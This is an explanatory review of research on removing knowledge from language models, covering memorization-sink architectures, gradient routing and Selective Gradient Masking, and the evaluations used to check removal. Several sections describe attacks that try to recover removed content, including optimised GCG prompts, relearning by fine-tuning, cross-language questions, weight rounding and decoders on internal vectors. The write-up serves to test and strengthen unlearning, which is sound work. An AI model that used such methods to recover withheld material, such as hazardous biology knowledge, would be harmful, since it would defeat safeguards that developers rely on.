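Some article-specific facts are easy to guess. A model that has never read where a Norwegian composer went to school may still favour Oslo over Lima. For the comparison with retraining, the researchers split the article-specific facts by the score of a model trained without the article. Facts that scored above 1 are called inferred, and those that scored below 1 are called unique. If another article states the same fact in very different words, the software can miss the match. The retrained model would still have learned the fact from that other article, so the fact should usually be classed as inferred.

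### Removing one Wikipedia article

Ghosal and colleagues first compared Sink-On with Sink-Off on 200 randomly chosen facts per category. The distribution of truth ratios hardly changed for shared facts. For most article-specific facts, the ratio fell to nearly zero when the model ran with the next-closest article's mask, but for some it stayed high.

The exceptions were mostly inferred facts, which the retrained model could also predict. On average, Sink-Off matched the retrained model in all three categories. Its truth ratio was low for unique facts and stayed high for inferred and shared ones.

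Part of this agreement is built in, because the retrained model's own scores define two of the categories:

| Facts | Retrained model's score | What a failed removal would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | below 1 by definition | Sink-Off stays high because the fact is also stored outside the sinks |
| Inferred | above 1 by definition | Sink-Off drops because the removal took too much |
| Shared | not fixed by the definition | Sink-Off drops below both Sink-On and the retrained model |

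So the retrained model's low score on unique facts is not evidence. The Sink-Off score on the same facts is informative because the definition doesn't force it down, and so is the gap between it and the Sink-On score. The comparison on shared facts is the cleanest, because the retrained model wasn't used to choose them. The researchers made another clean comparison when they varied the size of the sink pool, using all article-specific facts without splitting them. Sink-Off stayed close to retraining there too.

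The sorting also introduces a subtler bias. Suppose that each retrained model has an even chance of scoring above 1 on each of 100 facts. The first retrained model would label about 50 of them unique, but a second one, trained with another random seed, would score above 1 on about 25 of those. So even a perfect removal would seem to leave more behind than retraining does. Retraining twice avoids this bias if one model is used to sort the facts and the other for the comparison.

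A few facts can dominate a mean truth ratio. If nine facts have a ratio of 0.5 and one has a ratio of 50, the mean is 5.45, although the model recalls only one of the ten. The 200 facts are also a small sample for a model with six million sources. Even if the model had forgotten all 200, up to about 1.5 per cent of all such facts could still survive (at 95 per cent confidence). Someone who asks for the removal of a particular article will want a test of that article, which may contain only a handful of usable facts.

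### Damage to related facts

The researchers also tried to remove articles with two post-hoc methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO). Gradient ascent can eventually wreck the model, and NPO is a gentler version of it. Let $\rho$ be the target text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. For one text, the loss that Ren and colleagues give then simplifies to

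$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\rho^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a setting. Differentiating this shows how the push fades: NPO pushes $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$ times as hard as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, it starts out equally strong, drops to 18 per cent of the strength when the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 2 per cent when it is a hundredth as likely.

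Ghosal and colleagues ran each method for up to five passes over the target article and tracked the truth ratio on its facts and on facts from similar articles. With both methods, the two ratios fell at about the same rate, so stopping early enough to protect knowledge of the similar articles would also leave knowledge of the target article in place.

The comparison is probably a little too favourable to NULLs. Many post-hoc methods add a second loss term to preserve other text, but the researchers seem to have trained on the target article alone. Including neighbouring articles in such a term might have protected some of the facts in those articles, although each removal would then require access to them.

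Neighbouring facts need a separate test, because a check on general text can completely miss damage to them. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested 12 unlearning methods on three sets of text: the target, related material that the model should keep, and unrelated text. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal vectors for the target text in random directions. When they used it to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security from Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose by a factor of around 10,000 on the target text and around 100 on the related material, but didn't change on the unrelated text.

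### Removing the Harry Potter books

The second NULLs model tests the removal of a large topic. It was trained on 3.8 billion tokens from 5,000 web clusters and the seven Harry Potter books. The comparison model was retrained on the web pages alone. It still had some knowledge of Harry Potter, since the web has plenty of reviews, fan fiction and quotations.

With the books' mask on (Sink-On), the NULLs model predicted text from the books better than the retrained model did. With the next-closest cluster's mask on instead (Sink-Off), its loss on that text matched the retrained model's. On 200 fill-in questions about the books, Sink-On again had a higher truth ratio than the retrained model, and Sink-Off matched it. The questions didn't use the books' own wording, so the sinks must have held knowledge that the model could use when the wording changed.

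Ghosal and colleagues also had the model continue passages from the books. The first prompt was the series' opening, "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four, Privet Drive, were proud". With the mask on, the model wrote about Hogwarts, Dudley and Madame Maxime, none of which the prompt names. With the mask off, it wrote about a city council and an association of colleges. Two other prompts gave similar results.

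Three prompts are only an illustration, and they also show how weak the model is. The text with the mask on isn't the book's real continuation and makes little sense, even though this must be one of the most quoted sentences in the series. The model had picked up names and style but couldn't recite this passage. A larger model that could reproduce whole pages would be a much harder test of removal, especially for copyright.

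### Trying to get the books back

Ordinary questions may miss knowledge that a cleverly chosen prompt can still bring out. The researchers used an automatic search called GCG, which changes the tokens of a prompt step by step until the model produces a chosen passage. The resulting prompts are often gibberish. To score them, they divided the length of the passage by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it:

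$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{\text{tokens in the passage}}{\text{tokens in the shortest prompt}}$$

If a 5-token prompt produces a 20-token sentence, the ratio of sentence length to prompt length is 4. The prompt is too short to spell out the sentence, so the model must supply most of the text. Predictable sentences also have high ratios in a model that never saw them, so the retrained model is the right comparison. With the books' mask off, the ratio was about the same as in the retrained model, so optimised prompts extracted about as much from both.

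In the relearning test, the attacker could also train the model. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one part of the books and measured the loss on another. The NULLs model with the mask off improved at the same pace as the retrained model. NPO had apparently removed the books from an ordinary model, but that model recovered them in fewer than ten training steps.

Neither attack used the books' sinks, so the results show that little of the books had leaked into the rest of the network. The attacks didn't test what someone with the weights could recover by switching the sinks back on.

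The researchers attacked only the Harry Potter model, and it isn't clear that the results carry over to single Wikipedia articles. The seven books have about 2,000 times as much text as an average article, so a single article has less to leak, but the Wikipedia model also has about 1,200 times as many sources sharing its sinks. Deeb and Roger's relearning test would suit the Wikipedia model. An assessor could disable several hundred articles, fine-tune the model on the unique facts from half of them, and ask it about the other half. If it did better than a model retrained without any of those articles, some of the facts must have survived.

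### Other ways of asking

The Wikipedia test asks each question in one format. A fuller audit would vary the wording and the language, since ordinary unlearning often fails there. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on new facts in one language, removed the facts in the same language, and then tested them in up to 173 others. They compared the probability of the right answer after unlearning, $p_U$, with its probability in the model that had learned the facts, $p_{FT}$, and in one trained without them, $p_O$:

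$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

$R$ is the share of access that remains, and $1-R$ the share removed. These are averages over models from three families:

| Method | Removed, same language | Removed, question in another language | Removed, question and answer in another language | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
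| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the target with ordinary training on text whose content the model should retain. Figures above 100 per cent mean that the right answer became less likely than it is in the model that never saw the facts, which is damage rather than better removal.

A fact removed using questions in one alphabet can remain accessible through questions in another. In one example, Skow and colleagues used questions in Hindi written in Latin letters to make a model forget an invented author's genre. The right answer's likelihood fell from 0.538 to under 0.001 for the question in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked it in the usual Hindi script. They also tested 25 kinds of paraphrase within a language. The answer tended to remain most accessible when they changed the way a question requests the information,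 for instance by using a modal verb such as "could".

NULLs should do better here, because disabling a mask doesn't involve training on any particular question, and the sinks stay off however the question is worded. But a trace in the shared neurons could still respond to some phrasings more than others, so the prediction needs to be tested. In a model trained on several languages, the developer would also have to decide whether the French and English articles on the same person count as one source or two.

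Direct questions can also miss knowledge that indirect questions reveal. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed facts from three models with six methods, then asked questions that need more than one step of reasoning. For example, to test whether a model has forgotten that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, they might ask on which continent he was a citizen. Forgetting varied a lot with the structure of the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, one method lowered accuracy by 64 per cent on chained questions like this one, but by only 28 per cent on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Some other methods raised accuracy on certain indirect questions.

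They also tried to recover the answers by rounding the weights to fewer bits, which developers often do to save memory. Of the answers that gradient ascent had seemed to remove from the same model, rounding brought back 86 per cent for direct questions and 89 per cent for indirect ones. This was probably because unlearning had changed the weights by less than one rounding step. Rounding can't bring back a neuron whose weights a developer has set to zero, so permanent ablation should withstand it.

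Qian and colleagues score each unlearned model by comparing it with the original, not with a model that never learned the fact. A model that doesn't know Louis Joseph's citizenship might still guess Europe from his name. Some apparent leaks could therefore be reasonable inferences, which removing a source is supposed to leave intact. For NULLs, an assessor could use a retrained model to sort indirect questions, as Ghosal and colleagues did with direct ones.

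### Testing for traces of the text

A membership test checks whether a model shows signs of having been trained on a text, without asking it about the content. The usual sign is that the model predicts the text unusually well. The assessor scores the deleted texts and texts the model never saw, then computes how often a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other. This number, the ROC-AUC, is 0.5 if the scores don't distinguish the groups and close to 0 or 1 if they separate them well. Many researchers treat 0.5 as proof of forgetting.

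In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) show that this test can be wrong in both directions. They fine-tuned two small models on a set of records, then repeated the fine-tuning from the start without some of them. The test should have given a result near 0.5 for the retrained models, which had never trained on the omitted records. The result was about 0.47 for abstracts of scientific papers, but for passages from books it was 0.12 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so a perfect removal would have failed the test.

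The problem was the comparison group, at least in the model Gulati and Wunder examined further. The supposedly unseen passages came from a different kind of book than the deleted ones, and the test detected this difference. When Gulati and Wunder instead compared the deleted passages with unused ones from the same pool, the second model's score rose to 0.52.

It is easier to make the opposite error and mistake a ruined model for one that has forgotten the deleted records. In one experiment, Gulati and Wunder applied gradient ascent at seven strengths while also training on the records to keep. Four strengths brought the membership test score close to 0.5, but all four multiplied the perplexity on the records to keep by at least 12. A model this damaged predicts all text badly and no longer distinguishes one text from another. Gulati and Wunder therefore require the same model to pass the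 membership test, change mainly on the deleted records, and keep its general performance. None of the post-hoc methods they could properly assess met all three requirements at any setting they tried.

They also repeated the original fine-tuning with different randomness to see how much the loss changes without any deletion. On average, it changed far less than it did after retraining without the records. The same control would help with the Wikipedia results, because a single fact's truth ratio may vary much more between training runs than an average over many records does.

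A membership test for NULLs would be fairly simple to design. Before training, the developer could set aside some Wikipedia articles at random, and later compare them with articles whose masks have been disabled. The two groups would differ only in whether the model had trained on them, and the developer could use a retrained model to confirm that the test works.

### Looking inside the model

All of the tests so far depend on a model's outputs, but its internal vectors can contain information that the outputs don't reveal. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) show mathematically why in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. A model's last layer turns its final internal vector $R$ into a score for each word, $V = WR + b$. Suppose moving $R$ in some direction raises every word's score by the same amount. The word probabilities stay the same because they depend only on differences between scores. For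 example, the model gives Oslo and Lima equal probability whether both score 2.0 or both score 5.0. But $R$ has changed, and someone who could read it might learn from its position that the answer is Oslo.

Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $Z$ the word the model produces, and $C$ the text so far. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that

$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S; R) \ge \tfrac12\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

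where $I$ is mutual information, as in Deeb and Roger's definition of erasing. The number $\mu_S$ is how far the fact moves the vector in that direction, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how much this varies between facts, and $\tau^2$ is the amount of noise. $\varepsilon$ measures how unequally the words' scores respond to the movement. If it is zero, the output contains no information about the fact, however much of it the vector holds. The proof assumes a simple kind of noise, and it establishes only that such hiding is possible.

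Experiments suggest that removed answers can often still be recovered from a model's internal vectors. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder on each layer's vectors to produce the removed answers, using some of the removed questions for training and others for testing. One test question asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, a model with 7 billion weights answered 2004, but a decoder reading a layer near the end gave the correct year, 2005. One correct answer could be a lucky guess, but they found substantial leakage on three benchmarks. Since some answers are predictable from the question, the fairest baseline, as with relearning, would be the same decoder trained on a model retrained without the removed facts.

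Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for knowledge without training a decoder. They take the model's internal vector for a question about a subject such as Harry Potter and subtract the vector for the same question with the identifying name replaced. If the model knows the subject, these differences should point in similar directions across questions. In all ten models they tested, the differences agreed more for Harry Potter than for the fictional writers in *TOFU*. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B's answers about the removed subject had no overlap with the correct ones, but two of the main measures of agreement had hardly changed.

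The method is only a rough guide to what an attacker could recover. Its correlation with the success of attacks that put helpful examples in the prompt had a magnitude of about 0.5. For two other kinds of attack, the related measures correlated in the opposite direction, and no measure reliably predicted the success of membership tests. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while those from *TOFU* concern separate people, which may account for part of the contrast.

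Testing a model's outputs only on the removed subject can also miss damage to other subjects. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* compared six models that had 254 million weights each and trained on the same Wikipedia text, but kept biology separate from other subjects to different degrees. If unlearning raised each model's loss on biology by 0.4, a test on biology alone would rate the removals as equally good. But with two of the three unlearning methods, the loss on other subjects rose about four times as much in the most entangled model as in the best separated ones, and with the third it rose 1.3 times as much. A method that does little harm in one model may therefore do much more in another.

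Ghosal and colleagues tested what their models output and how fast they relearn, but not their internal vectors. Peleg and colleagues say that the ideal check on measurements of internal vectors is a model trained from scratch without the concept, but that this is usually too expensive. For the Harry Potter books, that model already exists. Training the same decoder on it and on the NULLs model with the books' mask off would take little compute. If the decoder recovered more about the books from the NULLs model, the shared neurons or the attention layers must have kept some of that information.

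## How many sources one model can keep separate

The Wikipedia model draws about six million masks from a pool of only 8,000 sinks per layer, so its articles have to share sinks. Sharing increases as articles are added, and at some point their details must either overwrite one another or stay in the shared neurons, where no mask can remove them.

### How much the masks overlap

There is no shortage of masks. The number of ways to choose 100 sinks from 8,000 is

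$$\binom{8000}{100} = \frac{8000!}{100!\;7900!} \approx 10^{232}$$

Six million articles form only about 18 trillion pairs, so two of them will practically never get the same mask. (All the overlap figures here are calculations from the published settings, not measurements.)

A sink in one article's mask has a chance of 100 in 8,000, or 1.25 per cent, of also being in another's. Ghosal and colleagues call this the overlap ratio. Two masks therefore share 100 × 0.0125 = 1.25 sinks per layer on average. About 28 per cent of pairs share none, and fewer than 1 per cent share five or more. Even the most similar of the six million other masks probably contains only about ten of an article's 100 sinks.

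About 75,000 articles still share each sink. Giving every article 100 sinks of its own would take 600 million sinks per layer. NULLs use gated MLPs, a common variant in which each neuron has two key vectors and one value vector. If each vector had 2,000 numbers, a single layer would need 3.6 trillion weights, thousands of times as many as the whole model has now.

In one pass over Wikipedia, six million articles train each shared neuron, but only 75,000 train each sink, which is why an article's details survive in the sinks. The overlap ratio depends only on the sizes of the mask and the pool, so it stays at 1.25 per cent as the developer adds articles. But the number of articles per sink grows, and would double to 150,000 with twelve million articles. A low overlap ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can take on more sources.

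### Deleting one article after another

If a developer removes an article by never applying its mask again, the other articles lose nothing, even after a million such removals. Zeroing an article's sinks permanently uses up the pool. With independent masks, the share of the pool that survives $k$ deletions is

$$(1 - 0.0125)^k$$

| Articles deleted | Share of the pool zeroed | Sinks per layer left to an average remaining article |
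|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 98.75 |
| 10 | 12% | 88 |
| 55 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 72% | 28 |
| 366 | 99% | 1 |

Deleting 55 articles, less than a thousandth of one per cent of Wikipedia, would zero half of the pool. A larger pool helps, but to delete 10,000 articles and leave the others 90 per cent of their sinks, a developer would need about 9.5 million sinks per layer.

Nobody seems to have measured how much worse a model recalls an article after the article loses half its sinks. Ghosal and colleagues describe permanent zeroing but report no test of it. Their Sink-Off tests only switch to another mask and leave all the weights intact. Losing 50 sinks might do little harm if several sinks hold each fact redundantly, but it could make a fact unrecoverable if the fact needs most of its sinks. To find out, researchers could zero the sinks of 10, 55 and 100 random articles, then ask the model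 about other articles with their own masks on. This would take little compute because the deletions require no training.

Damage from repeated removals is a known problem with post-hoc methods. Ren and colleagues point out that if each removal reduces a model's usefulness by 3 per cent, 20 in a row can reduce it by up to 45 per cent. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested four successive removal requests on a benchmark of news articles. With SimNPO, the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell by 37.1 per cent between the first request and the fourth. With an extra loss term that separates the removed text from other text inside the model, the score fell by only 3.0 per cent, but the later removals were less thorough.

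The damage can also accelerate. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), successive removals harmed a model more than the same removals done independently, and the difference grew with each one. Earlier removals had already weakened some of the later targets, so repeating the full procedure on them overshot. Zeroing sinks should avoid this problem because it involves no optimisation. The hundredth deletion would also zero only about 29 intact sinks per layer, compared with 100 for the first, though most of the pool would be gone by then.

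A developer could limit the harm by reserving part of the pool for articles likely to attract deletion requests, such as biographies of living people. Deletions would then mainly damage other articles in that group. But the group's masks would overlap more, and nobody has tested such a layout. A company that controls access to its model can more simply stop applying masks as requests come in, and retrain before it publishes any weights.

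### Changing the size of the pool and the masks

Ghosal and colleagues trained models on a quarter of Wikipedia, about 1.5 million articles, to see how crowding affects learning and removal. They measured the truth ratio on article-specific facts.

In one experiment, the pool size varied while each article kept the same number of sinks. A smaller pool makes the masks overlap more. As the overlap rose, the Sink-On truth ratio fell, so the model recalled less even with the right mask. The gap between Sink-Off and the retrained model also widened slightly, which suggests that a little article-specific knowledge had leaked into the parts of the network that every article trains.

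Interference between articles could explain both results. But a smaller pool also has fewer weights, so the model may have recalled less because it had less room. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Another experiment kept the overlap ratio fixed and gave each article more sinks. Increasing the number from 50 to 250 raised the mean Sink-On truth ratio from about 1 to about 5.8, though a few facts may account for much of the rise. It had no consistent effect on the Sink-Off ratio. At a truth ratio of about 1, the model hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so 50 sinks were too few for the model to learn much.

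The drawback is that the pool has to grow with the masks if the overlap ratio stays fixed, so the model with 250 sinks per article needs five times as large a pool as the model with 50. At the main model's overlap ratio, the pool would grow from 4,000 to 20,000 sinks per layer.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the size of the sink pool mainly affects how much the model learns, and has much less effect on whether a developer can remove what was learned. The evidence supports this within the range they tested.

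Neither experiment adds articles to a fixed pool, which would be the most direct way to find the limit. The overlap experiment is a partial substitute, because raising the overlap puts more articles on each sink, as adding articles would. With 1.5 million articles, an overlap ratio of 5 per cent puts 75,000 on each sink, as in the full Wikipedia model. The results suggest that adding articles would weaken recall well before it spoiled removal. But with a larger collection, the model also goes longer between passes over the same article and can forget more in that time. Settling the question would require training the same architecture on, say, one, three and six million articles and comparing each model with a retrained one.

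### How much knowledge fits into the weights

Even when masks don't overlap, the capacity of the weights limits how much they can store. Researchers measure this capacity in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects, employers and genders. Specifying one of 200 cities takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, and a complete profile takes 47.6 bits. They varied the number of people and the size of the model, and found that models could store at most about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

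Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained small models on strings of random tokens. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict a string better than chance only if it has memorised part of it. They made the training set larger until the total amount memorised stopped rising.

These figures give a rough upper limit for the Wikipedia model. It has about a billion weights in total, or 167 per article. If all of them belonged to the sink pool, each article would have this much room:

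| Bits per weight | Training data behind the estimate | Bits per article | Equivalent in invented biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 167 | 3.5 |
| 2 | Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 333 | 7 |
| 3.6 | Random strings, trained until memorisation levelled off | 600 | 12.6 |

With six facts in each biography, this comes to between 20 and 75 short facts per article. That is plenty for an article on a small village, but a long biographical article contains more.

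The true figure is probably well below even the first row, because the model saw each article only seven times and some of its weights are in the shared neurons and the attention layers. Gated MLPs may lower it further, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that these MLPs reduced capacity by a factor of up to 1.3 at 100 exposures. But an article's sinks don't need room for facts that many other articles also state, because the shared neurons can hold those.

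With a fixed number of weights, having ten times as many sources leaves a tenth of the capacity for each. Sixty million articles would get between 17 and 60 bits each, enough for about one invented biography at most. There is no sharp maximum number of sources, because the developer can keep generating distinct masks while the model stores less about each source.

Removal depends on what happens when the pool is full. Morris and colleagues found that once ordinary text exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less of each passage and relies more on general patterns. If NULLs behave the same way, overfilling the pool would mainly reduce the model's knowledge. It would be worse if details ended up in the attention layers, which have no masks. Allen-Zhu and Li showed that this is possible, as models without MLPs still stored close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures. At 100 exposures,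 removing the MLPs cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5, so attention may be less of a risk when the model is trained on each article only seven times.

Evidence from mixture-of-experts models suggests that a model need not waste much capacity when it uses only 7 per cent of its MLP neurons at a time. These models split each MLP into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used 8.8 per cent of their weights at a time. Ordinary models stored only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much knowledge per weight. NULLs use random, overlapping masks, whereas a mixture-of-experts model learns to choose between separate blocks, but the result shows that mostly inactive weights can hold a lot of knowledge.

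Researchers still disagree about how widely the rule of a few bits per weight applies. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) supports something close to it in theory, by giving a formula for building MLPs that store $F$ facts. The number of weights these MLPs need is roughly proportional to $F \log F$, which grows only slightly faster than $F$.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, report that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with the width of its layers. They argue that earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. But their own models were tiny and were trained on at most 49,920 facts, each shown up to 40,000 times. Each invented person or place also had its own token, so the number of token vectors grew with the number of facts, and Basareh and colleagues leave these vectors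 out of their weight count. A Wikipedia model has to spell names using a fixed vocabulary and is trained on each article only a few times. Their result is therefore a reason to treat the limits in the table as rough, but it doesn't make it likely that the Wikipedia model stores far more.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much more pessimistic estimate, that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes. Basareh and colleagues object that capacity in that study was still rising at 100 passes and levelled off only at about 1,000. NULLs made only seven passes over Wikipedia, and the estimate is a warning that limited repetition can matter as much as the number of weights.

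Too little repetition would be an even greater problem on the open web, where many pages appear only once. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on biographies repeated 100 times, mixed with seven times as much text about people who rarely came up. The other text cut the model's capacity for the repeated biographies to about a twentieth. With a special token at the start of each repeated biography, capacity fell only to about half. A mask might help in a similar way, because it also marks where a text comes from and keeps most other text out of the source's sinks. But it can't add repetitions of a page that appears only once.

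### What separation costs in ability

Reserving most neurons for particular articles might make a model worse at everything else. Ghosal and colleagues compared NULLs with an ordinary transformer on four multiple-choice tests: easy science exams (ARC-Easy), sentences with an ambiguous reference (Winogrande), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and more science questions (SciQ).

| Test | NULLs | Ordinary model | Random guessing |
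|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.428 | 0.434 | 0.25 |
| Winogrande | 0.530 | 0.510 | 0.50 |
| PIQA | 0.643 | 0.645 | 0.50 |
| SciQ | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.560 | 0.555 | 0.375 |

The averages are almost the same, and neither model is consistently ahead. Winogrande adds little to the comparison because both models score close to chance on it. The published margins of error, between 0.009 and 0.016 per test, are about what the limited number of questions alone would produce, so they probably don't include differences between training runs. A real loss of about one percentage point could go unnoticed. A stronger model would be a harder test because it has more abilities that could be damaged.

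The ordinary model had the same total number of weights as NULLs, but it uses all its MLP neurons for every token, while NULLs use 600 of 8,500 per layer. NULLs therefore match a model with about 14 times as many active MLP neurons. This sparsity doesn't save any computation in the published code, which calculates all 8,500 activations and then multiplies most of them by zero. A faster version could skip the inactive neurons.

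Another useful baseline would be an ordinary model with only 600 neurons per layer. If it did equally well on the four tests, the sinks would add nothing to general ability, and the shared neurons and attention layers would account for the scores. Ghosal and colleagues also don't report which mask was on during these tests. The test questions don't come from Wikipedia articles, so it isn't obvious which mask to use.

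NULLs also did about as well as an ordinary model of the same size on article-specific facts, so separating the articles doesn't seem to reduce how much the model knows. If the researchers supplied the correct mask, as in their Sink-On tests, NULLs had some advantage, because the mask provided the roughly 22 bits of information needed to pick one article out of six million, while the ordinary model had to work out the subject from the question alone.

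### Larger models

The Wikipedia model shows that the number of sources can reach the millions, far more than the 5,001 in the Harry Potter model. Both models have about a billion weights, so they don't show whether the method works in larger ones. Ghosal and colleagues list the lack of substantially larger models as a limitation.

Two related methods give some reason for optimism. Ghosal and colleagues found that memorization sinks worked better in larger models, and Roland and colleagues tested their removable modules in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. But neither method gives each of millions of sources its own mask.

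More weights could make it easier or harder to keep sources separate. A larger model has room for a larger pool, which would reduce the overlap and leave more space for each article. But it may also learn facts from fewer repetitions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites evidence that models with 7 billion weights acquire facts more effectively than models with 1 billion. If the shared neurons in a large model can learn a name in a single pass and keep it until the next, training on other articles may no longer erase it, and switching off the sinks would leave more of the article's information in the model. Testing this would take at least two training runs at each model size, one for NULLs and one for a retrained model to compare them with.

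## Isolating broad capabilities in removable modules

A developer who wants to withhold virology from most users needs to isolate one capability that the model learns from thousands of research papers, web pages and news reports, many of them unlabeled. Giving each document its own sinks would help little, because the shared neurons learn whatever many documents have in common. Methods for removing capabilities instead reserve one block of weights for the whole domain and limit what the rest of the model can learn from text about it.

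### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed the technique that Boglioni and colleagues later used to write personal data into chosen weights. It uses the label of each training example to decide which parts of the network may learn from it. The whole network still takes part in the prediction. If $h$ is a layer's output and $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones for the current example, the code replaces $h$ with

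$$\tilde h = m \odot h + (1-m) \odot \mathrm{stop}(h)$$

The function "stop" returns its input unchanged but has zero gradient. The two terms add up to $h$, so the prediction stays the same, but the gradient flows back only through the entries where $m$ is 1.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons with random weights to some of the layers.
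2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On selected tokens of the target text, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, to zero or even below it, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on other text to repair the damage.

The researchers tested this on children's stories, using a model with 28 million weights. The target was every story that mentions a forest, a tree or a woodland, about a fifth of the collection. When all of these stories had labels, filtering them out and training a new model on the rest gave the removal that was hardest to reverse. When some labels were missing, the procedure removed more than filtering did, because filtering leaves the unlabelled forest stories in the training data. The procedure also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as the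 researchers routed more text.

They also tried the technique on a model with 700 million weights, routing what it learned from 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion was hardly selective. After fine-tuning on web text and a relearning test with two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The difference was almost as large when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the deleted neurons had held more than those words.

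### Selective Gradient Masking

Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients of activations, which has two drawbacks. It prevents changes to a neuron's key vector but not to its value vector, whose gradient comes from the layer's output and never passes through the mask. It also blocks the gradient earlier layers would have received through that neuron, which distorts their updates. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid both problems with Selective Gradient Masking. Their code calculates all the gradients as usual and then sets those of the protected weights to zero.

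The method reserves a few MLP neurons and one attention head per layer for the target domain. It treats training text in one of three ways, depending on its label:

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | on | reserved weights only |
| Labelled as safe | off | all other weights |
| Unlabelled | on | all weights |

Switching off the reserved weights on safe text trains the rest of the model to work without them. This should prevent the co-adaptation that spoiled Ghosal and colleagues' experiment with strictly divided neurons. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

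Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its ability to use Spanish. To imitate an imperfect classifier, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. A model trained on filtered data learned a good deal of Spanish even when the filter missed only a small share of these stories, while Selective Gradient Masking was much less sensitive to missed stories.

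Leakage was measured by estimating how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the ablated model. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After ablation, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, equivalent to only 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled text leaking into the remaining weights. With filtering, this figure is 100 per cent by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny.

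The other experiment is more realistic. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which makes up 3.7 per cent of the text. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels, with whatever errors it makes. They compared the result with a weak filter, which drops only biology articles, and a strict one, which also drops medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less training compute an ordinary model would need to do equally well on each kind of text. A high figure is good for biology and bad for everything else:

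| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models were trained on more text about other subjects in the time saved on biology. Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology and kept much more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did, but lost the equivalent of about 5 per cent of the training compute on general knowledge. The researchers also tested a variant that, much like memorization sinks, let biology text update all the attention weights and value vectors. At the same loss on other subjects, it removed less biology than either filter.

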